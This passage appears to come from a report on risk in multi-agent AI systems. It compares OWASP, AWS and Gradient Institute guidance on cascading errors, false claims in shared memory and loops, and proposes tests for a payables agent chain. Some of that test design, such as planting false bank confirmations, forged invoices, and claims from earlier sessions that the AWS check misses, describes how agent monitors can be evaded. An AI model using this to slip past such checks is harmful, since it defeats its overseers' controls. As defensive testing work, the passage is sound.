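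Three sets of guidance address parts of this problem. The security organisation OWASP lists cascading failures as ASI08 in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. The security company Tenable (2025) summarises the entry as a single error or false signal in one agent spreading through connected agents and growing as it spreads. Examples in another vendor's summary, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, include agents that reinforce each other's errors by relying on each other's outputs. PointGuard AI also lists controls, including isolation between components, short-lived credentials, tamper-evident logs and *circuit breakers*, which cut the connection between the part that plans and the part that acts.

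AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* focuses on false claims that agents store in shared memory. It recommends comparing each output with its source before storing it, and warns against relying on a model's stated confidence. If a check finds a false claim, the program flags everything the agent stored in that session and notifies the other agents.

The Gradient Institute's guide, by Reid and colleagues, is the broadest. It describes six failure modes, including errors that spread between agents and conversations that get stuck in loops. It covers how to identify and analyse risks, but leaves each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable and how to treat them.

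| Guidance | Endless loops | Deadlocks | False claims | Can a company test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ASI08, as summarised by PointGuard AI | Only as errors that reinforce each other | No specific control | Yes | Partly |
| AWS | No | No | Yes | Mostly, after choosing thresholds |
| Reid and colleagues | Yes, as conversational loops | Not one of the six modes | Yes | It offers methods, not pass marks |

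Some of the OWASP controls can be tested directly. A tester can trip the circuit breaker and count the payments that still go through, try to pay with an expired credential, or change an old log entry and check whether the program detects the change. "Zero-trust design", which is also in PointGuard's summary, is too general to test until the company specifies what each component must check.

The AWS steps are easier to test because most of them describe a specific action. A tester can plant a false bank confirmation, check whether the program stores it, and count how many related entries it flags and how many agents receive the warning. The company has to choose its own threshold for the comparison, since AWS says only that the threshold should be higher where safety is critical. The test should also include a claim from an earlier session, because the AWS circuit breaker flags only what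 the agent stored in the current session. A forged invoice is another useful case because its false claims match their source.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, each exposing the organisation to slightly more risk of harm. A payables chain could start with the simulated bank and then process real invoices while a person releases every payment. After that, the company could let it pay small amounts to suppliers whose accounts have not changed. The pass marks should apply again at each stage, because real invoices will contain faults that nobody thought to inject.
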